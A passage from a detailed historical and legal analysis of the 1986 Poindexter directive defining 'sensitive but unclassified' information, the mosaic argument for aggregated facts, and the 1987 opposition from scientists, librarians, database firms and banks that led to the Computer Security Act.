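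Reed contrasted them with Social Security earnings records and the financial information held by the Securities and Exchange Commission. These were also sensitive, but he placed them outside NSDD-145 because their loss would not affect national security. He wanted the administration to define what the directive covered and to deal with the rest separately.

In September a second GAO official told another House subcommittee that the scope was still unspecified (Socolar, 1985, *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985*). Socolar also said that a policy led by the Defense Department would probably overspend on unclassified information, because the department treated cost as secondary when it countered a threat, while the Bureau of Standards started from cost. He agreed that some unclassified information needed protection, but said this did not mean the Defense Department had to decide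 how to protect it.

At the same hearings, Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee, assured Congress that NSDD-145 was directed solely at information affecting national security interests, according to *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987).

### The July 1986 draft

The Steering Group first met in December 1985, fifteen months after Reagan created it. It told Latham to prepare a comprehensive policy on sensitive but unclassified information and to let agency heads determine what was sensitive to "national interests". Within three months of Latham's assurance, the group had returned to the broader idea dropped from the final text of NSDD-145.

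The resulting draft and its covering memoranda are in a CIA file catalogued as *Letter to Thomas F. Connolly from William J. Casey*. On 1 July 1986 the National Security Council's executive secretary sent the draft to seven officials: Latham; the NSA director; and one each from State, the Treasury, Justice, the budget office and the intelligence community staff. He asked for comments within two weeks. The CIA's representative replied on 11 July, in one substantive sentence, that the draft was acceptable as written. Outsiders had no comparable chance to comment, whereas when the budget office revised its own rules on federal information in March 1985, it published the draft for public comment.

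The wording changed in important ways between July and October.

| | Draft of July 1986 | Policy of 29 October 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests at stake | The "national interest", including defense, foreign relations and many civilian subjects | "National security or other Federal Government interests" |
| Harms | Loss, misuse, destruction, and unauthorized manipulation or alteration | Disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction |
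| Information covered | Government information while federal systems were carrying or processing it | Any information that met the test |
| Help from the NSA director | The director "shall provide" it | The director gives it "when requested" |

The last change reduced the NSA's role. The others made the category wider or less clear. The July definition described possible harm to government information inside federal machines, a computer security problem. It did not mention disclosure, although "loss" could include theft by a spy. The October version listed disclosure first and removed the reference to federal machines from the definition.

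### The definition, clause by clause

The final text, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986), defined sensitive but unclassified information by what might happen to it. Its first clause listed "disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration, or destruction", any one of which could make information sensitive. Alteration and destruction, unlike disclosure, damage accuracy and availability rather than secrecy, so the definition could cover information that everybody is supposed to read. A flight-safety notice counted as sensitive, even though the government wanted every pilot to see it, because a plane might crash if an intruder changed the notice.

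The next clause of the Poindexter directive required only that one of these events "could adversely affect" an interest, so possible harm of any size was enough. Even the lowest level of classification required damage that officials could reasonably expect.

One kind of interest was national security, which the directive explained as "unclassified matters that relate to the national defense or the foreign relations" of the government. The 1982 classification order covered the same two subjects but narrowed them with a list of ten fields, which the directive did not include.

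The definition also referred to "other Federal Government interests", which were "related, but not limited to" a wide range of economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law-enforcement information, whether it belonged to the government or derived from it. The list covered much of what civilian departments do, and "not limited to" allowed other subjects to be added. It was also a strange way to define interests, because it listed subjects without explaining the government's stake in each one.

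A final clause added the privacy or confidentiality of personal and commercial information that citizens had given the government. This covered the Social Security records that Reed had placed outside NSDD-145, and probably most of the Securities and Exchange Commission's files.

There was a reasonable case for including financial and medical records. The government had a duty to protect them, and the House subcommittee's 1984 report had suggested a system of categories for such data when it was sensitive. The same passwords and locks can protect both a medical file and a list of fuel deliveries. But Congress had not asked the Defense Department to lead that work, and NSDD-145 gave the department a leading role only because the subject was supposed to be national security.

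The Steering Group's authority to add the extra interests is also doubtful. NSDD-145 allowed the group to recommend revisions "for Presidential approval", but Poindexter's covering memorandum mentioned only the group's own approval. Reagan may have agreed privately, but these documents show no presidential approval for widening the category he had limited.

### Who decided, and who had to obey

Agency heads decided what information was sensitive, except for intelligence sources and methods, where the director of central intelligence decided. Agency heads were to consider their agency's responsibilities, policies and experience, statutory requirements, and the NSA director's guidance on what adversaries had targeted. Each agency then had to find the systems that held its sensitive information, assess the threat to them, and pay to protect them.

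The Poindexter directive gave officials broad discretion. The secretary of agriculture, who could not classify information under Reagan's 1982 list, could now declare any of the department's information sensitive. Unlike the 1982 order, the directive did not forbid officials to use the label to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It also did not require a written reason, a date for review or a way to appeal.

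The same arrangement gives some reason to doubt the fear that the NSA would decide what Americans could know. Under the text, the NSA could not declare the Agriculture Department's data sensitive. It had more say over how agencies would protect the data they had labeled sensitive, because its director approved the standards and equipment for doing so.

The policy applied to all executive departments and agencies "and entities, including their contractors", that electronically stored, processed or sent sensitive information. It clearly bound contractors, but what else counted as an "entity" was less clear. The better-supported reading excludes database companies that sold government-derived information, because the title referred to federal systems and the detailed instructions directed agency heads to deal with their own agency's information. The broader reading has some support, since the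 July draft had limited this section to "Federal Government information" and the final version did not.

The directive did not mention commercial databases or the Freedom of Information Act, and it did not tell any agency to withhold anything from the public. Because Congress had set the act's exemptions by statute, calling a document sensitive gave an agency no new legal ground for refusing a request.

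### Protecting a system and restricting its readers

Supporters could describe the directive as a computer security measure. Poindexter's foreword referred to "system protection and safeguards", and under the policy, protection was to match the risk. On this reading, an agency holding a public document might need only a backup copy and a password for the staff who could edit it.

The NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (July 1987) shows what system protection meant in practice. It gave agencies and contractors five years to add four features to computers whose users had different permissions. Each computer had to identify every user, record security-related events, let people see only what they were authorized to see, and stop one user from recovering data another had left behind. In a payroll office, these controls would stop a clerk from reading a colleague's medical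 claim and record an attempt to change a salary.

None of this determines who should have authorization. An agency could let the whole public read a file and only three employees change it, and the system would still be secure. Restricting who can read the file is a separate decision that needs its own reasons. For example, a library can require a password to edit its catalog without affecting visitors, but it would affect them if it let only approved visitors search the catalog.

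The word "disclosure" in the Poindexter definition combined these decisions, because protecting information from disclosure requires deciding who should not have it. An agency that labeled a file sensitive because its disclosure could do harm had already concluded that some people should not see it, but the directive did not say how to decide which people.

Socolar made a similar point to Congress in February 1987. He acknowledged that a sensitive label required only protection against unauthorized disclosure and did not settle who had legitimate access. Yet he thought it "inevitable" that labeling files and placing them under security measures would limit access to them. At the time, many people could search whole government and private databases freely, and he asked whether they could still do so once someone had decided that the files were sensitive. He suggested that before labeling a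 system, agencies give public notice explaining their reasons and any limits they planned to put on access.

The NSA had already supplied some evidence for his prediction. In January 1987 its director, William Odom, issued the NTISSC's *Office Automation Security Guideline* (1987), which gave advice on personal computers and word processors and adopted the Poindexter definition. The guideline said that people needed no security clearance for sensitive but unclassified information, but that "all access is based solely on need to know". Need to know is a rule for classified information that lets people see something only if their work requires it, which would exclude a curious citizen. The guideline was only advisory and did not change anyone's rights under the Freedom of Information Act, but it turned a definition about protecting systems, issued within the previous three months, into a rule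 about who could read the information.

The guideline also meant that the label could spread unintentionally through storage habits, not just through decisions by agency heads. It treated everything on a disk as being as sensitive as the most sensitive item there, because an ordinary user could not know exactly where the machine had written each file. In one of its examples, a floppy disk held both personnel records and a file of federal salary tables, which are public. Staff had to treat the tables as sensitive and could not copy the file to an ordinary disk. They could release the tables only by printing them and checking the printout by hand. This was sensible security advice given the computers of 1987.

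### Four items under the definition

The Poindexter definition covered a tax return, a contractor's test results, a crop forecast and a published physics abstract, but the label would have affected them very differently.

Tax returns probably fell outside NSDD-145, for the same reason that Social Security earnings did, but the 1986 directive's privacy clause covered them. Tax law already made returns confidential, so the label did not change who could read them. The label could still improve the security of the computers that held them, but it would also involve a military agency in protecting those computers.

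A contractor's unclassified results from vibration tests on a missile fin, for example, could count as sensitive under NSDD-145 because they concern national defense. Both directives required protection for such information. If export controls applied to the data, the 1983 statute on technical data already let the Defense Department withhold its copy from the public. NSDD-145 added computer security to that existing power to restrict readers.

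The crop forecast is a harder case because its sensitivity changes with time. Before the Agriculture Department publishes a forecast, a leak could let a trader profit or help a foreign government buy grain cheaply. Under NSDD-145, an official would have had to connect this harm to national security. The Poindexter directive listed agricultural information, so no such connection was needed. After publication, an intruder could still alter the figures in the department's computer, so the forecast remained sensitive under the definition. If the department then followed the January guideline, it would restrict published figures to people with a need to know.

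The abstract of a published physics paper in a federal database would be technological information, and it might also be government-derived if a federal grant paid for the research. The risk of tampering would justify ordinary computer security. NSDD-189 protected the reporting of such research, and the Poindexter directive could not override that protection because it was not a statute. But NSDD-189 did not address electronic indexes of papers already in print. An official who wanted to limit who could search such an index would have needed to explain how a spy could do harm with a summary available in any physics library. The most plausible explanation was that a spy could learn something harmful by reading thousands of summaries together.

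## Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Lawyers and intelligence officers use the term "mosaic argument" for the claim that individually harmless facts can reveal something damaging when someone collects them. The White House made this argument near the start of NSDD-145, warning that separate unclassified items could often expose secrets "when taken in aggregate". For example, one notice might list fuel deliveries to an air base, another might cancel the mechanics' leave, and a third might order cold-weather clothing. Together they could show that a squadron was about to move north.

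In the same month, September 1984, the Pentagon applied the idea to databases outside the government. It claimed in a position paper that these databases saved Soviet military industries "years of scientific research and testing time" and millions of rubles. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) noted that the Pentagon cited no evidence for this. The magazine had a stake in the dispute because its publisher, the American Institute of Physics, produced one of the databases at risk. Still, a claim about years of saved work needs at least one example, such as a Soviet project that skipped a round of tests because of an American abstract.

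The Pentagon was also describing a different harm from the one in NSDD-145, which was that a spy could work out a secret from open facts. A Soviet engineer who used a database to find a useful article in minutes instead of weeks only saved time, as American engineers did with the same databases. If saving an adversary time were enough to make information sensitive, almost all published science would be sensitive.

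To get from the observation about facts to a restriction on databases, a supporter has to accept five claims:

1. Facts combine, so that a set of items can reveal something damaging that no single item reveals.
2. Computers make combining them cheap.
3. Adversaries will collect the items and combine them.
4. Withholding some of the items prevents this.
5. The gain in security exceeds the cost to people who use the information lawfully.

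The sentence in NSDD-145 is only about combining facts. Someone can accept it and still oppose a restriction that would not work or would cost too much. Jaffer (2010) drew a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*, writing that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world but that people usually offer it as an argument.

### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The best-known American example of combining facts is Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, which did not depend on a database. Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote it from public sources, and *The Progressive* planned to publish it. The Energy Department argued that the article contained Restricted Data, nuclear information that is "born classified." In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required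 them to sign nondisclosure agreements, so they could not attend the closed hearings on the article.

The government dropped the case during the appeal, after similar information had appeared independently, and the magazine published the article. Physics Today incorrectly wrote in January 1987 that the editors had argued successfully before the Supreme Court that everything in the article came from open literature. The case never reached that court. The government's withdrawal left unsettled whether it can suppress a secret that someone assembles from public facts.

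The Morland case supports the claim that harmless facts can add up to a secret, since the government would probably not have gone to court if it had thought his account was badly wrong. But officials were trying to block his article, and the facts he had assembled were already public. Anyone else with the same question could assemble them too, so the injunction against one magazine only delayed disclosure.

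The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tested the idea on its own records. *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2019 D.C. Circuit appeals court decision, recounts that FBI director William Webster described the test, called "Operation Mosaic", in 1982. Webster warned that people could expose sources or investigations by combining records released under the Freedom of Information Act with later releases or with what they already knew. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest for organized crime and foreign counterintelligence.

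Suppose the FBI releases a memo that hides an informant's name but describes a conversation at a dinner. A crime boss who knows that only three men were there now has three suspects. A second memo, about a meeting that only one of the three attended, identifies the informant.

The test itself is hard to assess. In *Operation Mosaic*, a public request for the FBI's records of the test, Gradecki (2016) wrote that none of the results had ever been made public. The FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. Ryan Shapiro, who made similar requests, sued the FBI. The D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not adequately explained its handling of some files and returned that part of the case to the lower court, but it did not rule on whether the theory was sound.

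### Databases and Soviet collectors

The Senate intelligence committee connected the argument to computers in October 1986. According to Physics Today, the committee thought that large databases and sophisticated search techniques made it relatively easy for foreign agents to piece together material that could deserve to be classified top secret.

Computers made it easier to find information. One service, Physics Briefs, offered abstracts from 130,000 journals, reports, theses and other papers, far more than anyone could search quickly in print. Combining the results was harder than finding them, because the user still had to know what to ask and understand how the abstracts fitted together. Abstracts also rarely contain the practical know-how that had most worried the Corson panel.

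There was good evidence that the Soviet Union would try to piece secrets together from harmless facts. The Pentagon's 1985 report had shown Soviet collectors working from ministries' lists of wanted technology. Searches are more productive when analysts have specific questions, which such lists provide. There was much less evidence that the Soviets had succeeded with open material alone. The Corson panel had seen no documented case of serious loss, and *Physics Today* described no new case from the Pentagon's report.

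After September 2001, the same worry shifted to terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (2006) repeated one estimate that adversaries get up to 80 percent of their intelligence from open sources, and another of 90 percent. The 80 percent figure came from a national laboratory's question-and-answer page. Even if the estimates are right, they do not show how much of the information was harmful, or how much became harmful only when combined.

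### Which piece should officials withhold?

If adversaries do combine facts, officials who want to stop them must know which facts to withhold. The Pentagon's 1984 paper recommended that officials "thoroughly screen all candidate database entries" and then keep sensitive government information out of public databases or limit it to American and allied defense contractors. But if each entry looks harmless alone, as the mosaic argument assumes, screening entries one at a time will miss the danger, so officials would have to examine combinations.

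The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entries. A database of *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Items | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million |
| 130,000 | about 8.4 billion | about 366 trillion |

The last row treats Physics Briefs as 130,000 single items. At one minute per item or pair and 2,000 working hours a year, one reviewer could read every item in about thirteen months but would need about 70,000 years to check every pair.

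A bigger staff would not solve the problem. Foster (2026) reports that the government paid 5,628 employees $723.4 million in a year to answer nearly 1.5 million FOIA requests, or about one request per employee per working day. Working full-time, those employees would need twelve and a half years to check every pair in this one database, and more than 500,000 years to check every group of three. Each new abstract would add 130,000 pairs, or thirteen months of work for one person.

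These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because reviewers could skip papers on the age of stars and look only at subjects with military uses. If that left 1,300 items, one person could check the pairs in about seven years, though groups of three would still take about 3,000 years. Spies cannot check every combination either. They start with a question, such as how to make a submarine quieter, and look for pieces that help answer it. If the government has a specific secret to protect, a reviewer can likewise start from the secret and look for facts that point to it.

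The mosaic argument is much more convincing for protecting an informant's identity than for restricting a physics database. The FBI knows the informant's name, controls its own files, and can look for details that would give the name away. The operator of a physics database does not know which weapon a Soviet designer has in mind or what the designer has already read. The operator may also lack the clearance to know the secret, which would make it hard to recognize a clue to it.

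Restricting information can show a careful reader where to look next. During his research, Morland got Representative Ronald Dellums to send the Energy Department a series of questions about plutonium production, and the department responded by classifying the questions.

Officials can avoid some of these problems by reviewing a finished compilation instead of its pieces. The 1982 classification order already allowed them to consider the damage that information could do "in the context of other information". The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department typically puts review clauses in its contracts for outside research, and that officials use these reviews when they consider information sensitive because of how it has been combined. These methods would not have applied to a journalist like Morland, who had no contract with the government. But they let officials judge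 an actual combination without having to label every fact that might become part of one.

### Copies in print and on other computers

Withholding a fact also achieves little if an adversary can get it elsewhere. Libraries around the world held printed copies of physics journals. Physics Briefs ran through service centers in Japan and West Germany as well as the United States, so a rule for American operators would not necessarily have kept Soviet readers from using it.

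Supporters of controls could reasonably reply that they only needed to take away the fast searches that made facts easy to combine, without hiding any single paper. That might have slowed a lone spy with little time, but it would have mattered less to a government that could pay people to read journals in a library.

Better evidence on the value of withholding copies came in 2004 from *Mapping the Risks*, a study of maps and other information about places. RAND, a research organization, wrote it for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a Defense Department mapping and imagery agency, after officials had begun restricting such information because of the 2001 attacks. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published this kind of information. They then chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive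 details about important sites, such as dams and oil refineries.

For each dataset, the researchers judged whether an attacker would find it useful and whether the same information was available elsewhere. At most 37 datasets, fewer than 6 percent, appeared useful. At most six, fewer than 1 percent, appeared both useful and unique, and agencies had already stopped making those public. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

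A large part of the reason was that the same information was available elsewhere. The researchers also searched more than 2,000 nonfederal websites and found more than 300 alternative sources, including companies, universities and local governments. In one case study, the location of the Houchin offshore platform appeared on a federal map, a commercial nautical chart and a Santa Barbara County map, so removing the federal map would not have hidden it. Attackers could also visit many sites in person, or change their plans to suit what they knew.

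The researchers deliberately looked for the most sensitive datasets, which strengthens these findings. The study is good evidence that withholding one agency's copy often fails to keep a fact from an adversary. But it did not test the mosaic argument, because RAND excluded new information that someone might create by combining sources. RAND also warned that its results did not rule out harm from aggregation. The headline of its press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), is therefore fair only for datasets taken one at a time. Terrorists choosing targets also need different information than a Soviet ministry developing a weapon would.

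RAND made an exception for information that reveals hidden weaknesses, such as a choke point in a power grid. An analyst might find one by comparing several maps that each look harmless. RAND advised identifying such information by the specific ways an attacker might use it. Under that standard, an official could protect the maps that expose the choke point, but could not restrict every map of the grid just because someone might eventually find a use for it.

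### How courts treat the argument

Agencies have often used the mosaic argument in American courts to defend their refusal of FOIA requests. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which may help to place others even if it is "not of obvious importance in itself". This is true, but it makes a refusal very hard to challenge, because the person asking for a record cannot show that no adversary has the related information.

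*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen 2005) was the first detailed study of the subject. David Pozen, then a law student, found that agencies had used the theory more aggressively after September 2001. In the abstract, reprinted in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he called the theory "essentially valid" but said that agencies and courts had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely.

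Pozen's examples in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, included *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. In that case, the government defended closing a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public because details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this argument for all the hearings together, without looking at the risk in each. The judges said they could not see the mosaic themselves, which Pozen thought was a strange reason to defer to the government.

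Courts have reason to defer to intelligence agencies, which know more than judges about what information adversaries already have. Pozen agreed that courts should give weight to that knowledge, but thought they should still check whether a threat was realistic. He knew of only one FOIA case in which the government had lost a mosaic claim, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that let agents delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court examined that claim for itself, found it too weak, and ordered the statistics released.

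Pozen pointed out that the government usually wins national security cases of every kind, so its record in the mosaic cases is weaker evidence of undue deference than it seems. His more general objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agency can make a mosaic claim about almost anything, because people always interpret new information in light of what they already know.

Judges have also accepted, in cases where secrecy was not the issue, that facts can reveal more together than separately. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the FBI to withhold a compiled criminal record on privacy grounds, even though the separate entries might be public in scattered courthouses. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor later supported some version of a mosaic approach to surveillance, in which the length of monitoring and the amount of information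 matter. Used this way, the argument limits government surveillance instead of protecting government files. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, objected that the government uses the idea both to keep information from the public and to gather more for itself.

An agency that refuses a FOIA request has to defend the refusal if the requester sues. But the Poindexter directive provided no appeal, and an official could label information sensitive because of what it might reveal when combined with other information, without identifying that other information.

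### The cost to lawful users

A restriction that keeps facts from an adversary may still do more harm than good. People who live near a chemical plant or a gas pipeline need to know where it is. RAND therefore advised officials to compare the security benefit of a restriction with what society would lose, but it found no comprehensive studies of the value of public access. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the controls introduced after 2001 said that poor information sharing with the public and emergency workers could weaken protection against attacks, and that some controls kept scientists from information they needed to develop defenses.

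Opponents of the 1986 directive had made much the same case about databases. According to Physics Today, few of them objected to protecting information vital to national security, but they argued that restricting unclassified information hurt the United States more than its adversaries. The magazine gave no figures to support this, so neither the opponents nor the Pentagon had shown how large the effects would be.

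The harm from restricting a database was more certain than the benefit, though. A chemist would lose access immediately, while the country would benefit only if an adversary wanted that particular combination of facts, could understand it, and could not get the missing piece elsewhere. The risk of someone combining facts could justify protecting a few of them around a known secret, but it is a weak basis for restricting whole databases.

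## Who opposed the directive, and why was it withdrawn in 1987?

The dispute over databases began before Poindexter signed his directive in October 1986. That spring, the Air Force was considering a plan to move "sensitive" unclassified information from open databases to a separate one that only United States citizens could search. Conn (1986) quoted a front-page story about the plan in *Export Control and the IEEE*, a message to an online discussion group. The story came from the newspaper of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. The Air Force was looking at a government service, the National Technical Information Service, and at private ones, including Chemical Abstracts and Lockheed's Dialog.

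According to the newspaper, the Air Force was responding to "concern about technology transfer in general" more than to any specific incidents. It completed a secret report on foreign use of Western databases on 30 June 1986. By then the IEEE had objected. The Information Industry Association, which represented sellers of electronic information, was planning a fall seminar with speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the American Library Association. Much of the opposition to the Poindexter directive had therefore formed before the directive existed.

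The FBI, the CIA and the NSA also made well-publicized visits to database firms and asked how they might control their subscribers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which did not name the firms. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), its report on a bill about federal computers, that some officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of LEXIS and NEXIS. Mead Data Central ran both databases, which lawyers and journalists used heavily. Asking firms how they might control subscribers is not ordering them to do it, but a company that gets the question from three security agencies may reasonably expect an order to follow.

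### Fountaine's speech

The White House did not announce the Poindexter directive or publish it in the *Federal Register*. Harold Relyea, a specialist in government secrecy at the Congressional Research Service, complained of its "fugitive, furtive nature". According to *Physics Today*, the public first heard of it on 11 November 1986, when Diane Fountaine, the Pentagon's director of information systems, spoke at the Information Industry Association's convention in New York.

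Two versions of Fountaine's key remark survive. Physics Today quoted Fountaine as saying that the question was not whether "we're going to protect information" but "where will the controls be applied?" In a draft transcript from the association, which the Office of Technology Assessment used, Fountaine said the issue was "what information we are going to protect", and referred to information within industry as well as within the government.

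The transcript is probably closer to what was said because it keeps some of the clumsiness of speech, although the association that supplied it was a party to the dispute. The magazine's version has the alarming word "controls", but only the transcript mentions industry, so the transcript is not clearly more reassuring. In both versions, Fountaine treated the decision to protect information as already made.

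According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Fountaine apparently meant to reassure the audience that the restrictions would affect Soviet access to American databases, not access by American scientists and engineers. But a company could not turn away Soviet readers without identifying all its readers, and a university in Vienna might have dozens of people using one subscription. Jack Simpson, the president of Mead Data Central, recalled that association members asked how they could deny access to customers "here and abroad" and how anyone could expect them to police their systems.

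*The New York Times* covered the story within a day under the headline "Pentagon Weighs Data Bank Curbs", and on 1 December *Business Week* asked whether databases were a threat to national security.

A short remark at a trade convention mattered much more than it otherwise would have, because the audience had no published policy to compare it with. Secrecy was a general problem with Reagan's security directives. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988) reported that about 200 had been issued since 1981 and that the public had seen five. Earlier presidents had also kept similar papers secret.

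Representative Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, had pointed out at a June 1985 hearing on NSDD-145 that officials might avoid public notice, normal rulemaking procedures, and congressional oversight by calling a rule a national security directive. That October, Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, told Glickman's subcommittee that he had not seen the directive and had played no part in it, though he led a government-wide study of computer crime. Robert Conley, a former Treasury official who had worked on the policy, replied that "all of the government agencies" had been invited to the meetings.

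### The bill and the hearings

Congress had a bill ready to deal with the problem. In 1985 Glickman had proposed making the National Bureau of Standards responsible for computer-security training. His bill reached the House floor at the end of the 1985–86 Congress but fell short of the two-thirds majority required under the procedure used. The NSA had worked against it. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, an undated memorandum apparently about this earlier bill, described the NSA's strategy as "one of delay" in the hope that Congress would run out of time.

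On 6 January 1987, Glickman and Jack Brooks introduced a stronger version, H.R. 145, which would give the Bureau of Standards the main responsibility for protecting unclassified information in federal computers. Brooks, a Texas Democrat, chaired the House Committee on Government Operations. He had written the Brooks Act, on which the bureau's computer standards rested, so he was partly defending his own law. He compared NSDD-145 and the Poindexter directive to Orwell's "Big Brother", according to Physics Today, and objected to national policy coming from "the basement of the White House and the corridors of the Pentagon".

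A subcommittee of Brooks's committee held hearings on the bill on 25 and 26 February and 17 March, and the science committee held its own on 26 February. The record of the subcommittee's hearings, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), runs to more than 700 pages. GovInfo's *Computer Security Act*, an index to the *Congressional Record*, lists two officials who testified to both committees on 26 February: Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee that carried out NSDD-145, and William Odom, the director of the NSA.

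### Engineers and physicists

The engineers argued that restrictions would slow American research. John Richardson of the IEEE told the science committee that industry depended on the "unabridged dissemination" of unclassified technical information. He thought the directive could cover information from outside the government as well as the government's own. Unlike most witnesses, he also criticized the definition of "sensitive" in H.R. 145 as too broad, for the same reasons.

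Benjamin Leon, who chaired the IEEE's committee on technology transfer, wrote to the Air Force in May 1986 that he expected the separate database for sensitive information to hurt American allies and help the Soviet Union. An engineer in an allied country might find it easier to repeat research than to apply for permission to read about it. Soviet agencies would see that the Americans had collected their most valuable unclassified information in one place, and would spend heavily to gain access to it.

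Leon was too confident when he called Soviet success "certain", since guards can watch one database more closely than thousands of library shelves. But he was right that adversaries can use labels to learn what is worth stealing. The Air Force would have had to show that its protection would outweigh this risk, and a database open to every American citizen would have been hard to protect well.

The engineers had also recently experienced such controls. In April 1985, two weeks before a meeting of the optical engineering society whose San Diego symposium had collapsed in 1982, the Defense Department told the organizers to cancel a session of 43 papers. The two sides compromised, and speakers presented 28 of the papers in closed sessions to people who had been screened and had signed an agreement. That September, the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies wrote to the secretary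 of defense that they would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions in the future. Allowing only approved people to search a database would have imposed a similar restriction permanently.

Databases were becoming the main way for physicists to find the literature. The American Institute of Physics put abstracts from about 90 journals into SPIN, a database carried by Dialog. Physics Today wrote that electronic networks were steadily replacing letters, reports and journals as scientists' preferred way to communicate quickly. If that was right, officials could not restrict the databases and still claim to be leaving the journals open. SPIN also indexed journals translated from Russian, so barring Soviet-bloc users would have stopped Soviet physicists from searching an index of their own work.

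The physicists worried about the directive's effect on supercomputers as well as on the information they held. The National Science Foundation had set up five supercomputing centers at universities. Pentagon officials said the Poindexter directive applied to the foundation, as to every agency. The foundation replied that it no longer owned the machines and did not control their output. A separate interagency group was still studying who should have access to the machines, and Physics Today suggested that the directive might take effect at the centers before the group reported.

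### Librarians

Library associations also opposed the directive. Libraries regularly used two of the government services that Physics Today expected it to affect: the National Technical Information Service and Medline, the National Library of Medicine's index of medical research. Librarians in the 1980s often ran database searches for readers, so they would have had to enforce any rule about who could use a database. Such a rule would also have conflicted with the American Library Association's long-standing principle that libraries should not turn people away because of their origin or views.

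The FBI was already asking some librarians for this kind of help. Under its Library Awareness Program, which dated from the 1970s, agents visited scientific and technical libraries in New York and asked staff to report readers who might be working for Soviet intelligence. In June 1987 agents approached staff at a Columbia University library, and the program became public that September.

News of the FBI program came six months after the White House withdrew the Poindexter directive, so it cannot explain why library associations opposed the directive. But it does suggest that their fears were realistic. The FBI wanted librarians to watch people who were reading unclassified material, and it could ask them to do this without a new label for the material.

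### Database companies and banks

Simpson made the companies' case to the science committee. He did not object to the government restricting classified information, but he argued that no "magical transformation" took place when someone typed an unclassified document into a computer, so a document that was harmless in print was harmless in a database. This is a good argument against labeling a single document, but it does not address the mosaic argument, which is about documents in combination.

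Simpson also warned that the new policies could bring the industry "to a halt" and cancel out the productivity that lawyers, doctors, financiers and scientists had gained from it. If he meant the directive alone, he was exaggerating, because it did not order any company to do anything. But companies could still lose business. Foreign customers might leave a service if they thought American intelligence agencies were monitoring their searches, and companies that resold government databases would lose any that the producing agency decided to restrict.

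The Information Industry Association urged Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, to withdraw the category because Pentagon controls would hurt the companies' business. Socolar reported this in his testimony to Brooks's subcommittee on 25 February. He also reported a warning from a former general counsel of the federal Privacy Protection Study Commission that any change to open access would raise major First Amendment issues.

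Banks wanted more protection for their data, but they did not want to depend on the NSA for it. They used the Data Encryption Standard to protect money transfers, and the NSA was planning to replace it with secret designs in tamper-proof modules.

Geoffrey Turner, who managed communications security at BankAmerica, testified that this had already caused a "slowdown" in securing electronic transfers and developing new encryption. Banks had good reason to delay buying equipment because they could not tell which method other banks would be using in a few years. Turner's colleague Cheryl Helsing, who also chaired the American Bankers Association's data security committee, wanted a formal board through which companies could advise the government on such decisions.

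Under the NSA's change, users could still keep the products it had already endorsed, and the standard would remain available for the government's own electronic funds transfers. Not every company preferred the Bureau of Standards. David Pronko, whose firm made encryption devices for military and private customers, told the committee that the NSA took a more pragmatic and methodical approach to communications security. But the Office of Technology Assessment learned that in 1987 the bankers had unpublicized plans to bypass the NSA's secret methods.

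The decision on encryption came from the NSA's position under NSDD-145, not from the Poindexter directive. It gave the banks a reason to support the same bill as the librarians and physicists. This probably helped the bill, because members of Congress who were unmoved by academic freedom might still listen to bankers.

### The ACLU and the Bureau of Standards

Jerry Berman of the ACLU argued that the new category was unnecessary because the law already protected classified information, trade secrets and other proprietary information. He said an additional, vague category would mostly keep people from information that no law protected, and so weaken the public's right to know. Outside the hearing, the ACLU's legislative counsel told the press that the country was moving toward "the militarization of the flow of scientific information".

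Berman also objected to the NSA's role. The agency had no public charter, and he thought that if it had the power to decide what was sensitive, citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions. The Poindexter directive gave that power to agency heads, not the NSA. People could also still sue under the Freedom of Information Act if an agency refused them a record. Berman's point was stronger for people who lost access to a searchable database, because the act gave them a right to request records but not to search a particular computer system.

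The most damaging description of the directive came from Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, who told the science committee that its definition of sensitive information was "totally inclusionary". He said it covered any data anyone would spend money on. It therefore covered civilian data that the Brooks Act and the Privacy Act already governed, so either the directive conflicted with those laws or one had to take precedence over the other.

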